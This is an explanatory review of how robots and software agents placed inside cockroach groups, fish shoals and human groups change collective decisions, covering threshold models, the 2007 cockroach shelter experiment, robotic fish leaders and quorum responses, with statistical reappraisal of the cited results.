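# How artificial agents placed inside human and animal groups change what the groups decide

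## What it means to place an artificial agent inside a group

An embedded agent is a robot or computer program that takes part in a group as a member instead of directing it from outside. Biologists have put small robots among cockroaches and fish, and social scientists have put software among people playing coordination games, holding discussions or posting on websites. In each case, the researchers wanted to know whether a few artificial members could change what the whole group does, and how. The question now applies well outside the laboratory. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) describes AI agents as increasingly part of everyday teams, whereas they were once only tools that individuals used alone.

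An embedded agent differs from a tool in that it is a member of the group. If a manager asks a chatbot for advice before a meeting and then presents that advice herself, her colleagues respond to her. If the chatbot takes part in the meeting, they respond to the chatbot, and its next contribution depends on theirs. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) covers only machines that behave socially, meaning that they both influence the other actors in a system and respond to them. It excludes recommender systems, web crawlers and traffic-light controls, which it classes as background infrastructure.

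An embedded agent also differs from a leader or a rule imposed on the group. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) gives the example of a program that recommends how to divide up work. In one workplace, staff can question its recommendations and a manager decides. In another, the same program's recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any departure from them. The program has more influence in the second workplace because of the organisation's rules. An embedded agent has no such backing. Like any other member, it has a position, a set of possible moves and sometimes a voice. The others may still follow it, much as they might follow a well-informed colleague. In a real workplace the distinction can be unclear, since staff may suspect that an AI teammate carries their employer's authority.

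A bot is a software agent that acts through an ordinary participant's or user's position, such as a player's seat in an online game or a forum account. A language-model agent is a bot whose words or choices come from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce language.

### From decoys to language models

Researchers used artificial animals to study animal behaviour long before they had robots. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen worked with simple dummies and decoys, and *After 150 years of watching* (Abdai and Miklósi, 2022) treats the robots that researchers now place among animals as a continuation of that work. Researchers can use a dummy to find out which shape or colour triggers a response, but the dummy does not react to the animal.

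A machine does not become a member of a group just by moving among the animals in it. Nautilus' *Animals Bow to Their Mechanical Overlords* (2014) describes a robot sheepdog that drove a flock of ducks towards a chosen spot in 1999. Its builders had not designed it to pass for a duck, and it probably worked by scaring the birds. Many later robots looked like the animals around them but ran in open loop, meaning that they carried out preprogrammed movements whatever the animals did. *Closed-loop control of zebrafish behaviour in three dimensions using a robotic stimulus* (2018) describes most animal-robot experiments up to that time as open-loop. A closed-loop robot senses the animals and adjusts to them. Halloy, Sempo and colleagues put such robots among cockroaches in *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices* (2007) and called them "interactive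 decoys". Responsiveness is a matter of degree, however, and people in later experiments still treat some bots as fellow members even though those bots hold to one choice whatever the others do.

Before researchers placed artificial agents in human groups, they used confederates, group members who secretly follow the experimenters' instructions. The psychologist Solomon Asch surrounded his participants with confederates who gave wrong answers to a question about what they could see. His student Stanley Milgram had confederates stand on a pavement and gaze up at a tall building. In *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016) proposed using bots in this role in online field experiments. Human confederates suit small studies, but researchers cannot easily deploy them by the thousand or for months, and cannot assign them a new age or personality. Researchers can do all of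 this with bots, and can publish the code so that others can repeat the study. In 2017, Shirado and Christakis placed bots among people who were solving a colouring puzzle together.

Bots of that generation mostly chose from a few options, for example when picking a colour or deciding whether to cooperate. Language-model agents can also describe, argue and propose, so researchers can now study them in groups that work by talking. Research on such groups is still new. Hemmatian and colleagues note that most network research has studied either all-human or all-AI groups, and Yasseri and colleagues warn that a mechanism found among AI agents alone still has to be tested directly in populations that mix humans and AI.

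### How a small input can grow

A collective decision is an outcome of the whole group, such as a shared shelter, word, vote or plan, that arises from its members' interactions. It does not require discussion. In *Best-of-n decision making by human groups*, Coucke, Dorigo and colleagues (2026) had groups of seven to ten people steer identical avatars through a virtual space with four circular sites. Each group had 100 seconds to gather on the largest site. Participants could not speak or write, so they had only each other's movements to go by. A group had made its decision once all its avatars stood on the same site.

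Biologists use the term somewhat more strictly. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* (Jeanson, Dussutour and Fourcassié, 2012) reserves it for cases where a group picks one of several mutually exclusive options and stays together. Experiments on people often also measure outcomes that don't meet this definition, such as how many members of a network end up cooperating.

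A few artificial agents can matter because groups can magnify small differences, partly through positive feedback, in which an option becomes more attractive as more members choose it. Jeanson and colleagues describe honeybees that defend their hive against two identical lures. A bee that stings leaves its barbed stinger behind, and the stinger gives off an alarm scent that attracts other bees. If one lure happens to receive a few more stings at the start, it attracts more bees, which sting it in turn, until it has taken most of the attack. Which lure this happens to is a matter of chance. In trials with few stings, the amplification may never start. Opposing processes, such as crowding at a food source, also limit it. An artificial member would therefore have the most influence early, while the options are still close, and in a group active enough to amplify the difference.

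People also differ in how many others must act before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number or proportion a person's threshold. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first window still breaks, but nobody joins and the riot ends with one participant, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

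The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd taking part at time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops where F(r) = r. The whole crowd of N people joins only if, at every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people have a threshold of L or less. The altered crowd fails this test at L = 1.

An embedded agent that always joins could make the riot spread to everyone again if it replaced one of the two people with threshold 2. The count would then reach two, the remaining person with threshold 2 would join, and the rest would follow. But if the crowd had nobody with a threshold of 1 or 2, the agent would raise the count only to two, and nobody else would join. The same agent's effect can therefore depend on small differences between groups.

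Granovetter's example exaggerates this sensitivity because the people in it never act out of turn. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) ran the model with a small chance that a person joins too soon or fails to join when the threshold is met. At one of the noise levels they used, the error rate averaged 3 percent across the whole range. A little noise removed most of the unpredictability, since someone who joins early can carry the process across a gap in the thresholds. Real people also act out of turn, so one agent should usually have less influence than in the square.

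In that square everyone can count everyone else, but in most groups each member sees only some of the others. Researchers describe such a group as a network, in which each member is a node, an edge joins two members who interact, and a member's degree is its number of neighbours. Suppose one agent sits in a group of 20. If everyone can see everyone else, the agent is one of the 19 others whom each person watches. If the 20 sit in a ring and see only the member on either side, the agent makes up half of what its two neighbours see, and nobody else sees it. If those two change their behaviour, each of them makes up half of what the next person along sees, and the change can spread. Macy and Evtushenko point out that it can also stall, because the next person in line may see too little activity nearby to join, even though participation in the whole group has passed that person's threshold.

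### The basic experiment

The simplest test compares groups that contain the agent with groups that do not. *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* (2021) mixed agents into human groups in varying proportions and compared these groups with all-human and all-agent controls. The all-agent control shows how the programs behave without people. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) compared all-human groups with groups of three people and three artificial agents. The people in the mixed groups knew that agents were present but not which members were agents. The agent should normally replace a member, as Halloy and colleagues suggested for animal groups, because adding an agent also makes the group larger, and size alone can change the outcome.

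Comparing groups with and without an agent shows whether the agent mattered, but not which of its features made the difference. To find that out, researchers compare agents that differ in one trait. According to Krafft and colleagues, researchers using bots can vary a single action, an attribute such as the gender on the profile while the behaviour stays the same, or the algorithm that governs the behaviour. Live partners do not allow such clean comparisons. *Using a robotic fish to investigate individual differences in social responsiveness* (2018) explains that a live fish reacts to the fish under test, so the two influence each other and the experimenter cannot hold either side constant. A responsive robot brings back some of that difficulty, but the experimenter knows the rule by which it responds.

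Using covert agents usually involves deception, and disciplines disagree about whether that is acceptable. Psychologists permit it when the benefits justify it and participants learn the truth afterwards. Economists generally forbid it. According to Krafft and colleagues, this is mainly because people who expect deception may behave differently in later experiments, including experiments that don't use it.

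### Why the group is the unit of evidence

*Empirica* (Almaatouq, Becker and colleagues, 2020), a paper describing software for running group experiments online, uses the term "macro-level" for studies whose unit of analysis is a group, a market or an organisation. The choice of unit determines how much evidence a study contains. Thirty sessions of 20 people give 30 independent outcomes, not 600, because the members of a session influence one another, which is what the study examines. Once a group has settled on an option, its twentieth member adds almost no information about what groups do.

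Suppose 15 of the 30 groups contain an agent, and 10 of those reach agreement, compared with 5 of the 15 without one. This is weak evidence that the agents had an effect. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in seven if the agents did nothing. Counting people instead of groups would give 200 out of 300 against 100 out of 300, which would make an effect seem certain.

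Repeated trials raise the same problem. Coucke and colleagues recorded 554 trials, but these came from 32 sessions, and trials within a session share the same people and any habits they have formed. The researchers analysed them with mixed models, a type of regression that can account for trials coming from the same session. When a study measures each person, such as by their change of opinion, 600 people in 30 groups provide more information about individuals than 30 independent observations would, but less than 600 would.

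### Effects on individuals, relations and outcomes

An artificial agent placed in a group can affect the individuals who meet it, how the other members treat one another, and what the group decides. Any one of these can change without the others. In a committee of six people and one language-model agent that decides by majority vote, suppose five of the people favour a plan and the agent talks one of them out of it. The plan still passes by four votes to three. If the members get used to addressing the agent and stop questioning each other, their relations have changed, but the vote may not. If the people split three against three, the agent's vote decides the outcome even if the agent has not changed anyone's mind or how the members treat one another.

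Tsvetkova and colleagues call this last kind of change a first-order difference, in which the outcome shifts because machines act differently from people, even when the people behave as before. Second-order differences arise because people treat machines differently from other people, and because machines interact with each other. Third-order differences come from mutual influence. People can behave differently when they only suspect that a machine is present, and watching machines interact can change how people treat each other.

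Readers of an experiment therefore need to check whose behaviour the result includes. An agent that always contributes the maximum to a common fund raises the group's average by itself, so only the people's contributions can show whether it influenced anyone. Effects on how people treat one another are easiest to see between members who have no contact with the agent, or after the agent has left. Yasseri and colleagues caution that even behaviour that outlasts the encounter is not yet a new social norm, which would also need shared expectations and reinforcement across many further encounters.

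## Robots that changed where cockroaches shelter

American cockroaches (*Periplaneta americana*) rest in groups in dark places during the day. When a group has two suitable shelters, most of its members usually end up under the same one, although no cockroach leads the others or compares the two sites. In 2007, Halloy and colleagues replaced a quarter of such a group with robots to test whether the cockroaches would treat the robots as companions, and whether the robots could then change the group's choice of shelter.

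### The arena and the robots

The arena was a circle one metre across with a paper floor. Two plastic discs, each 15 centimetres wide and covered in red film, hung three centimetres above the floor, and the cockroaches could rest in the shade beneath them. One layer of film made a light shelter (100 lux), and two layers made a dark one (75 lux). The light level on the open floor was 355 lux. Either shelter had room for the whole group.

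The researchers ran 30 three-hour trials with groups of 16 cockroaches and another 30 with groups of 12 cockroaches and 4 robots. All the cockroaches were adult males. The researchers tested each cockroach once and laid fresh paper before every trial so that no scent remained from the last one, which means each trial counts as an independent outcome.

The robots were boxes, 41 by 30 millimetres, that covered about twice as much floor as a cockroach and looked nothing like one. They moved without remote control, could tell cockroaches, other robots, walls and shelters apart, and could sense how dark a shelter was. To make the robots smell like cockroaches, the researchers extracted the hydrocarbons that coat the bodies of adult males and wrapped the robots in filter paper soaked in the extract. The paper carried the same amount of hydrocarbons per square centimetre as a living cockroach.

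The robots' odour strongly affected how long cockroaches stayed with them. When two cockroaches met outside the shelters, they stayed in contact for 9.5 seconds on average. A cockroach stayed with a scented robot for 7.5 seconds and with an unscented one for only 2.5 seconds. The difference between real cockroaches and scented robots could easily be chance, and the robot averages come from just 24 encounters with scented robots and 27 with unscented ones. José Halloy, who coordinated the project, says in Scientific American's *Robotic Roaches Mess with Real Bugs' Minds* that cockroaches avoided the robots without the smell. To be accepted, a robot therefore needed a matching odour, and it also had to behave suitably, for instance by not bumping into the insects too often.

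### How company keeps a cockroach in place

Halloy and colleagues used a mathematical model both to explain the cockroaches' choices and to program the robots. In the model, a cockroach wanders at random and stays longer where it is dark or where others are resting. Darkness does not help it find a shelter, and the researchers counted an average of about 24 entries each into dark and light shelters.

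Suppose that a shelter holds x cockroaches and r robots. Each cockroach outside enters it at a rate, per second, of

R = μ [1 − (x + ωr)/S].

μ is the rate of entering an empty shelter, S is the number of cockroaches that fit under it, and ω is the number of cockroaches that take up as much floor space as one robot. The crowding term, in square brackets, falls from 1 when the shelter is empty to 0 when it is full.

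Each cockroach already under the shelter leaves at a rate of

Q = θ / (1 + ρ[(x + βr)/S]ⁿ).

The parameter θ is the rate at which a cockroach would leave if company had no effect on it, and it is lower for a dark shelter than for a light one. The parameter ρ is the strength of the effect of company, and n determines how steeply that effect grows with the number of companions. One robot has the same effect as β cockroaches. Each second, the number of cockroaches under the shelter changes by R times the number outside, minus Q times the number inside.

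Robots follow the same two equations with their own values of μ, θ, ρ and n. In their leaving rate, γ is the weight of each cockroach and δ the weight of each robot. The supplement to the paper gives these values, here with the robots set to prefer the light shelter:

| Parameter | Cockroaches | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| μ, rate of entering an empty shelter (per second) | 0.0027 | 0.0094 |
| θ, maximum rate of leaving the dark shelter (per second) | 0.44 | 0.04 |
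| θ, maximum rate of leaving the light shelter (per second) | 0.544 | 0.015 |
| ρ, strength of the effect of company | 4193 | 610 |
| n, steepness of that effect | 2 | 2 |
| Floor space, in cockroaches | 1 | 2 (ω) |
| S, capacity of a shelter, in cockroaches | 30 | 30 |
| Weight of a robot as company | 1 (β) | 1 (δ) |
| Weight of a cockroach as company | 1 | 1 (γ) |

When four cockroaches are under the light shelter, each leaves at a rate of 0.544 / (1 + 4193 × (4/30)²), or 0.0072 per second, so the average stay is about 2 minutes 20 seconds. If four robots join them, x + βr rises from 4 to 8, the leaving rate falls to 0.0018 per second, and the average stay rises to just over 9 minutes. Darkness lengthens the stay much less. Without the robots, the same four cockroaches would stay an average of about 2 minutes 50 seconds under the dark shelter.

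The value β = 1 is an approximation, because robots were somewhat less effective than real insects at keeping a cockroach from leaving. Under a light shelter, a cockroach resting with one robot left at a rate of 0.057 per second, compared with 0.041 for one resting with one other cockroach.

### Two stable outcomes

The leaving rate creates positive feedback. Suppose nine cockroaches rest under one of two identical dark shelters and five under the other. The formula predicts that the group of nine loses a member about every 95 seconds and the group of five about every 53 seconds, even though the smaller group has fewer members to lose. The crowding term partly offsets this, but it makes cockroaches only 16 percent slower to enter the fuller shelter. The smaller group therefore tends to lose members to the larger one.

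For 16 cockroaches and two identical shelters, the model has two stable outcomes, with most of the group under one shelter or most of it under the other. Early chance differences decide which occurs. If one shelter is darker, both outcomes remain possible, but most of the group is more likely to end up under the darker shelter.

These outcomes depend on group and shelter size. Live Science's *How Cockroaches Decide Where to Hang Out* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave 50 larvae a choice of three shelters. When each shelter could hold more than 50, all the larvae tended to crowd into one. When each could hold only 40, the larvae typically split into two groups of about 25 and left the third shelter empty. *How many more is different?* (2025) calculates from leaving rates measured in German cockroaches that groups below a critical size divide evenly between two shelters.

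A group of cockroaches can stay in the shelter it chose even after the reason for choosing it is gone. In *Emergence and retention of a collective memory in cockroaches*, Calvo Martín, Rodriguez Palacio and colleagues (2023) swapped the light levels of two shelters partway through a trial. Groups that had already settled in the darker shelter stayed there after it became the lighter one. Isolated cockroaches and small groups did not keep to their original shelter in this way.

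### What the mixed groups chose

Halloy and colleagues began with two identical dark shelters and robots that preferred darkness, as cockroaches do. They counted a trial as a choice if the final split was so uneven that random picks by each individual were unlikely to produce it. Groups of cockroaches and robots made a choice in 28 of 30 trials, with 75 percent of the cockroaches and 85 percent of the robots under the same shelter.

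The paper presents this as the same collective decision that cockroaches make without robots. However, the all-cockroach groups made a choice in only 20 of 30 trials, according to the supplement. By Fisher's exact test, a gap this wide between the mixed and all-cockroach groups would appear about one time in 50 if the robots made no difference, so the robots probably helped the groups settle. The parameters suggest that a few robots could give the cockroaches something to gather around. Robots entered shelters about three and a half times as fast as cockroaches did. By the formula, a robot alone under its preferred shelter stays for nearly two minutes, while a lone cockroach leaves within about 13 seconds.

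The researchers then made one shelter lighter. All-cockroach groups chose a shelter in 22 of 30 trials, and they chose the light one in 6 of those 22 (27 percent). For the mixed groups, the researchers swapped the robots' two values of θ so that the robots preferred light. These groups chose the light shelter 61 percent of the time.

The paper's main text gives the share of "the trials" in which mixed groups chose the light shelter as 61 percent, but no whole number of trials out of 30 gives that figure, so it must refer to the trials that ended in a choice. The supplement reports 22 such trials and uses 13 of 22 in its statistical test, but that is 59 percent, whereas 14 of 23 would be 61 percent. Whichever count is right, the mixed groups settled under the light shelter in 13 or 14 of all 30 trials, compared with 6 of 30 for cockroaches alone. The supplement is also inconsistent about the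 trials with identical shelters, reporting 20 and 28 choices in one place and 19 and 27 in another.

The evidence for the shift is weaker than the supplement's test suggests. The test treats the all-cockroach rate as exact, but that rate also comes from only 22 trials. In Fisher's exact test, which compares the two samples directly, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in 15 if the count is 13 of 22, or one time in 28 if it is 14 of 23.

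Mixed groups also contained four fewer cockroaches, which might have weakened the pull of the dark shelter by itself. A later study makes this unlikely to be the main cause. Canonge, Deneubourg and Sempo (2011), in *Group Living Enhances Individual Resources Discrimination*, used the same light levels and no robots. Their groups of ten chose the light shelter in about a third of the trials that ended in a choice, still far below 61 percent. (Their figures for groups of 16 match the 2007 results exactly, so they may come from the same trials.)

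Canonge and colleagues also help explain how so few robots could matter. Cockroaches tested alone showed no reliable preference between the two shelters, and fewer than 22 percent were under either one after three hours. The strong preference for darkness appeared only in groups, which amplified a small individual difference. The robots only had to outweigh that small difference early on. This might be harder in a larger group, since groups of 30 never chose the light shelter.

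### Whether the robots took part or only attracted

In the remaining 39 percent of choices, the mixed groups, including the robots, settled under the dark shelter. The robots' leaving rule explains this, because it makes a robot stay longer when it has more company. By the formula, a light-preferring robot stays under the dark shelter for an average of 42 seconds when alone, but about 23 minutes when eight cockroaches are there. That is longer than the average of about 13 minutes it stays under the light shelter with the three other robots.

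Halloy and colleagues conclude that the robots were not "a mere attractant" and took part in the decision. A scented object fixed under the light shelter could have attracted cockroaches, but it could not have followed them to the dark shelter. The trials do show influence in both directions. The researchers had programmed the robots to respond to cockroaches, and they found that cockroaches responded to the robots in much the same way.

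It is less clear how much the robots' responsiveness contributed to the 61 percent, because odour alone can strongly influence where cockroaches shelter. In one test with groups of ten cockroaches, the team put a motionless scented robot under one shelter and an unscented one under the other. In more than 66 percent of 24 trials, at least 80 percent of the cockroaches ended up with the scented robot. Freeberg, Risner and colleagues (2024), in *Conspecific and heterospecific cueing in shelter choices of Blaptica dubia cockroaches*, found a similar effect in another species using only paper that had lain in a cockroach colony. When the paper was under the darker shelter, 2 percent of the insects chose the lighter one, compared with 32 percent when the paper was under the lighter shelter.

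The 2007 experiment had no condition in which scented robots ignored the cockroaches and the shelters were unequal. That condition would have been a fairer test of whether the robots' responsiveness mattered. The model gives some reason to expect a difference between responsive and unresponsive robots, because it allows most of the robots to settle under one shelter and most of the cockroaches under the other when the two groups have little influence on each other.

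The claim in the paper's abstract that the robots produced "a global pattern not observed in their absence" is also too strong, because cockroaches without robots chose the light shelter six times. The robots made that outcome more common, as expected in a system that has two stable outcomes with or without them.

Datteri (2021), in *The creation of phenomena in interactive biorobotics*, objects more broadly that experiments like this one establish a new regularity without explaining it (for example, that groups gather in the light more often when their robots prefer it). In this case the model offers an explanation, with parameters taken from counts of individuals entering and leaving shelters. In 5,000 simulated trials per condition, mixed groups chose the light shelter 60 percent of the time, very close to the observed figure. For cockroaches alone, the model predicted 11 percent where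 the experiment found 27, so it gets the direction of the robots' effect right but overstates its size.

### Later tests and other species

In *Consensus driven by a minority in heterogenous groups of the cockroach* (2021), Calvo Martín, Eeckhout and colleagues report a comparable effect with a minority of living cockroaches. Young American cockroaches like the smell of peanut butter. The researchers used electric shocks to train some of them out of this preference, then offered groups of ten a scented and an unscented shelter. Untrained groups chose the scented shelter in 80 percent of trials, and trained groups in 37 percent. Groups of four untrained and six trained cockroaches agreed on a shelter in 33 of 35 trials, and chose the scented one in 64 percent of those 33.

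In the model that best fitted the results, untrained cockroaches found shelters almost three times as fast as trained ones. The untrained minority, like the robots, therefore probably tended to settle first, when a few residents make the most difference. Both minorities also had a different preference from the majority, and neither experiment shows how much of their influence came from speed and how much from preference.

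Cockroach groups can go against their members' individual preferences even without robots among them. Calvo Martín, Nicolis and colleagues (2019), in *Conflictual influence of humidity during shelter selection of the American cockroach*, found that isolated cockroaches chose the wetter of two shelters while groups chose the drier. A reversed group choice is therefore not enough to show that robots steered the group, so the 2007 robot experiment needed its all-cockroach control.

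None of these studies repeated the trials with light-preferring robots. *Automated optimisation of multi-level models of collective behaviour in a mixed society* (2016) extended the shelter models to mixed groups of robots and cockroaches of two species, but only in simulation. Halloy and colleagues tested only one proportion of robots, four in 16, so their results cannot show whether two would have been enough or whether there is a critical share of the kind that researchers later looked for in human conventions. The model treats all cockroaches as alike, but Planas-Sitjà, Nicolis and colleagues (2018), in *The interplay between personalities and social interactions*, found that groups of shy cockroaches, those that spend more time sheltered, gathered faster than groups of bold ones.

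The shelter model also fits German cockroaches, but the robots' disguise might not work on them. *Group recognition in the German cockroach* (2026) reports that these insects recognise their own group by the smell of its faeces. A robot coated only with body hydrocarbons might therefore be accepted as a cockroach but not as a member of the group. According to Nautilus, Halloy and the roboticist Francesco Mondada instead relied on imprinting in their work with chickens, using the attachment that newly hatched chicks form to almost any moving object. Fish may accept a robot for other reasons, including its colouring and the beat of its tail.

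## Robotic fish in live shoals

The 2007 cockroach trials did not compare responsive robots with robots that ignored the insects, so they did not establish how much responsiveness mattered. Researchers working with fish have since made that comparison, changed a robot's size or speed while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same, and tested how many artificial fish it takes to lead a shoal.

Robots had to smell right for cockroaches to accept them, but looks and movement seem to matter more for small fish. According to *Swimming with robots*, a review by Ijspeert, Mondada and colleagues (2026), guppies and golden shiners accept a replica more readily if it has realistic eyes and moves naturally, and zebrafish prefer replicas with the colour pattern of their own species.

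### A replica on a magnet

A guppy is about three centimetres long, which leaves little room for a motor and a battery, so most researchers who work with such small species put the machinery under the tank. In *Social competence improves the performance of biomimetic robots leading live fish*, Maxeiner, Hocke and colleagues (2023) used a square arena one metre across, filled with seven centimetres of water. A two-wheeled robot drove on a transparent pane beneath the arena, carrying a strong magnet that moved a 3D-printed guppy on a magnetic base inside the tank.

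One camera tracked the robot from below, and another filmed the live fish and the replica from above. A computer worked out all their positions and headings 25 times a second and sent the robot its next target. Researchers can use the same equipment for closed-loop trials, or for open-loop trials if they fix the robot's path in advance.

Open-loop work is still more common. Ijspeert and colleagues found 103 papers on interactions between robots and fish, of which 31 percent used closed-loop control. They sorted the papers with a chatbot, and on this question its answers matched an expert's in 93 percent of the cases they checked. Most of the closed-loop work on social behaviour dates from 2016 or later.

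Many of these experiments pair the robot with a single live fish. They can show what makes a fish follow, but studying a collective decision requires several live fish that can also follow or ignore each other.

### Size and speed

Large fish often lead shoals, but they also tend to swim faster and may behave differently in other ways, so it is hard to tell from watching live fish which of these traits the others follow. Bierbach, Mönck and colleagues (2020), in *Guppies Prefer to Follow Large (Robot) Leaders Irrespective of Own Size*, separated size from behaviour by sending replicas of 20, 25 and 30 millimetres along the same zigzag path at the same speed. They tested 88 female guppies, one at a time, and measured each fish's average distance from the replica over 50 seconds.

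The guppies stayed closer to larger replicas, regardless of their own size or boldness (how quickly they had left the starting shelter). Bierbach and colleagues report a p-value of 0.009, but their test statistic gives about 0.014. Either value supports an effect, but the test statistic implies a modest one, with replica size accounting for about a tenth of the variation in following distance that the fish's own size and boldness did not explain. Larger replicas are also easier to see, so the result does not show that guppies judge large fish to be better leaders.

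In *Motion cues tune social influence in shoaling fish*, Lemasson, Tanner and colleagues (2018) showed moving silhouettes of fish to zebrafish in a maze. Some silhouettes were leaders, which headed one way, and the rest were distractors. Lone zebrafish followed the leaders when the leaders moved much faster than the distractors, however many leaders there were.

### A robot that adjusted to wary fish

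Maxeiner and colleagues tested whether a robot leads fish better if it responds to their behavior. Guppies sometimes swim away when another fish approaches. The researchers programmed a "socially competent" robot to detect this and approach more carefully the next time.

Suppose a guppy moves from point f₀ to point f₁ in one time step, and let u be an arrow of length one that points from the fish to the robot. The program computes

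d = (f₁ − f₀) · u,

which is the distance the fish has moved towards the robot. A negative value means that it has moved away. The program disregards retreats that happen more than 56 centimetres from the robot and keeps a running average of the others, so a single dart has little effect. From this average it updates a "carefulness" value between 0 and 1. At 0, the robot heads straight for the fish at up to 30 centimetres per second. At 1, it moves at 8 centimetres per second and at right angles to the direction of the fish, so that it circles instead of closing in.

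Once the fish has stayed within 12 centimetres of the robot for two seconds, the robot sets off along the tank walls, and it keeps leading as long as the fish stays within 28 centimetres. The robot adapts first and then holds its own course. Researchers have since studied the same sequence in language-model agents.

The first experiment used 42 guppies, each tested alone for ten minutes. Half met the competent robot, and half met one that always approached with the same moderate care. In the median trial, an episode of following lasted 53.4 seconds on average with the competent robot and 3.1 seconds with the fixed one. If the two robots led equally well, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 60. The competent robot also needed fewer approaches, with a median of 7 against 26. Individual fish varied widely, and some never followed either robot.

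Responsiveness may not be the only reason for the difference. *Socially competent robots* (Landgraf, Moenck and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reported speeds of about 5.0 centimetres per second in trials with the competent robot and 7.2 in trials with the fixed one, so the guppies may have preferred a slower companion.

The second experiment, with 40 guppies, used a fairer control: a robot that picked a new carefulness value at random for each approach, from roughly the same range as the competent robot's. Speeds in the two sets of trials did not differ reliably. The median following episode lasted 24.4 seconds with the competent robot and 7.2 seconds with the random one, but chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in six. The fish also did not avoid the competent robot any less than the random one. Together, the experiments give fair evidence that a robot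 that adjusts its approach leads better than one that never changes it, but only weak evidence that adjusting to the fish works better than changing at random.

Maxeiner and colleagues also conclude that variable behaviour is attractive in itself, because guppies followed the random robot for a median total of 186 seconds and the fixed robot for 83 seconds. However, these figures come from separate experiments. Guppies followed the competent robot, which was the same in both, for 458 seconds in the first experiment and 342 in the second. This difference between the experiments is as large as the effect the researchers attribute to variability. Testing their conclusion would require comparing the random and fixed robots directly.

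When Landgraf and colleagues looked again at the random trials, they found that guppies that had become more avoidant mostly went on to follow if the robot happened to become more careful. This fits the idea that responsiveness helps. But they had also tried an "inverse" robot, which became bolder when a fish avoided it and more careful when a fish showed interest, and it led about as well as the competent one. Most guppies were curious at first, so the inverse robot quickly became careful and stayed that way. They left it out of the main comparison because they could not control for its speed. Its success suggests that a gentle approach may be enough, even if the robot does not become gentle in response to avoidance.

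### How many leaders a shoal needs

A leader that attracts a lone fish may have no effect on a shoal. Ward, Sumpter and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Quorum decision-making facilitates information transfer in fish shoals*, using three-spined sticklebacks and simple resin replicas. A motor towed the replicas through a Y-shaped maze to one of two refuges, and the researchers recorded which way the live fish went. They tested groups of one, two, four and eight live fish, with 20 trials for each combination of group size and replicas.

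A single replica reliably led lone fish and fish in pairs. In groups of four and eight, the tendency to follow it was too weak to distinguish from chance. When a second replica went the same way, fish in these larger groups followed reliably too. The live fish also influenced one another. When one replica went left and another went right, most of the group usually ended up on the same side.

Ward and colleagues explain these results with a quorum response. Ward, Krause and Sumpter (2012), in *Quorum Decision-Making in Foraging Fish Shoals*, define this as a steep rise in the probability that an animal does something once more than a threshold number of its companions are doing it. In the 2008 model, an undecided fish goes left in a given time step with probability

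P(left) = a + (m − a) Lᵏ / (Uᵏ + Lᵏ + Rᵏ).

L and R are the numbers of fish, live or artificial, that have recently gone left and right, and U is the number still undecided. The parameter a is the chance that a fish goes left without any prompting, m is the highest that chance can get, and k sets how sharply it responds to the number of leaders. If k is 1, each additional leader adds a little influence, but if k is well above 1, leaders have almost no effect until there are enough of them. The best fit to the trials without a predator was k = 3.2 and a = 0.0078.

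With these values, the fraction in the formula is 0.5 for a lone fish that has just seen one replica go left. For a fish in an undecided group of eight, it is only about 0.0013, which is less than the chance that the fish goes left unprompted, so one replica has little effect. A second replica raises the fraction ninefold, to about 0.012. If k were 1, the second replica would less than double it, from 0.11 to 0.20.

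The threshold in this model rises with the number of undecided fish and the number going the other way, so an embedded agent alone in a large, hesitant group will find it much harder to sway the others than the same agent with one companion.

Ward and colleagues then placed a model predator in one arm of the maze. Without replicas, only one lone fish in 20 swam past it. When a single replica swam past the predator, lone fish tended to follow, while fish in groups of four and eight mostly took the other arm. When two or more replicas swam past, fish in pairs followed 80 percent of the time, and groups of four or eight did so 30 to 40 percent of the time.

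A quorum response therefore protects a group from one member's error. If each fish has a 1-in-20 chance of going the wrong way, two fish will independently make the same mistake only about 1 time in 400, so two fish going the same way are much better evidence than one. In the researchers' simulations, groups of eight or more made fewer errors than lone individuals when k was above 1, but not when it was exactly 1. *Consensus Decision Making by Fish* (Sumpter, Krause and colleagues, 2008) also reports that larger shoals were better at telling apart replicas that differed slightly in appearance, and explains this with a quorum rule.

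A group's protection against one misleading agent depends on its members making their errors independently. An experimenter towed the two replicas together, but the live fish treated them as two separate pieces of evidence. A group that resists one misleading agent may still follow two that share a controller.

Sticklebacks show much the same response to live companions. In *Parasite-infected sticklebacks increase the risk-taking behaviour of uninfected group members* (2018), researchers mixed healthy fish with fish whose tapeworm infection had altered their escape behaviour, then simulated a bird attack. The healthy fish changed their response when infected fish outnumbered them. The researchers estimated k at 3.5 from how the healthy fish escaped and at 3.1 from how long they then stayed in the danger area. Both are close to the value Ward and colleagues obtained with resin replicas.

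### Robots among zebrafish

A robot can change how a shoal behaves even if the fish do not accept it as a member. In *Collective Response of Zebrafish Shoals to a Free-Swimming Robotic Fish*, Butail, Bartolini and Porfiri (2013) put a robot into a tank with three zebrafish at a time. They ran 48 trials, eight per condition, with 144 fish in total. The robot had zebrafish colours and swam in circles by beating its tail. A camera system kept it on course, but the robot did not respond to the fish.

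The zebrafish spread out as the robot swam faster, then drew closer together again when it sped up further. At that higher speed, they also came closest to matching its pace. The robot's speed did not reliably affect how well the fish aligned with one another. Even when the robot stayed still, the fish swam more slowly than they did without it.

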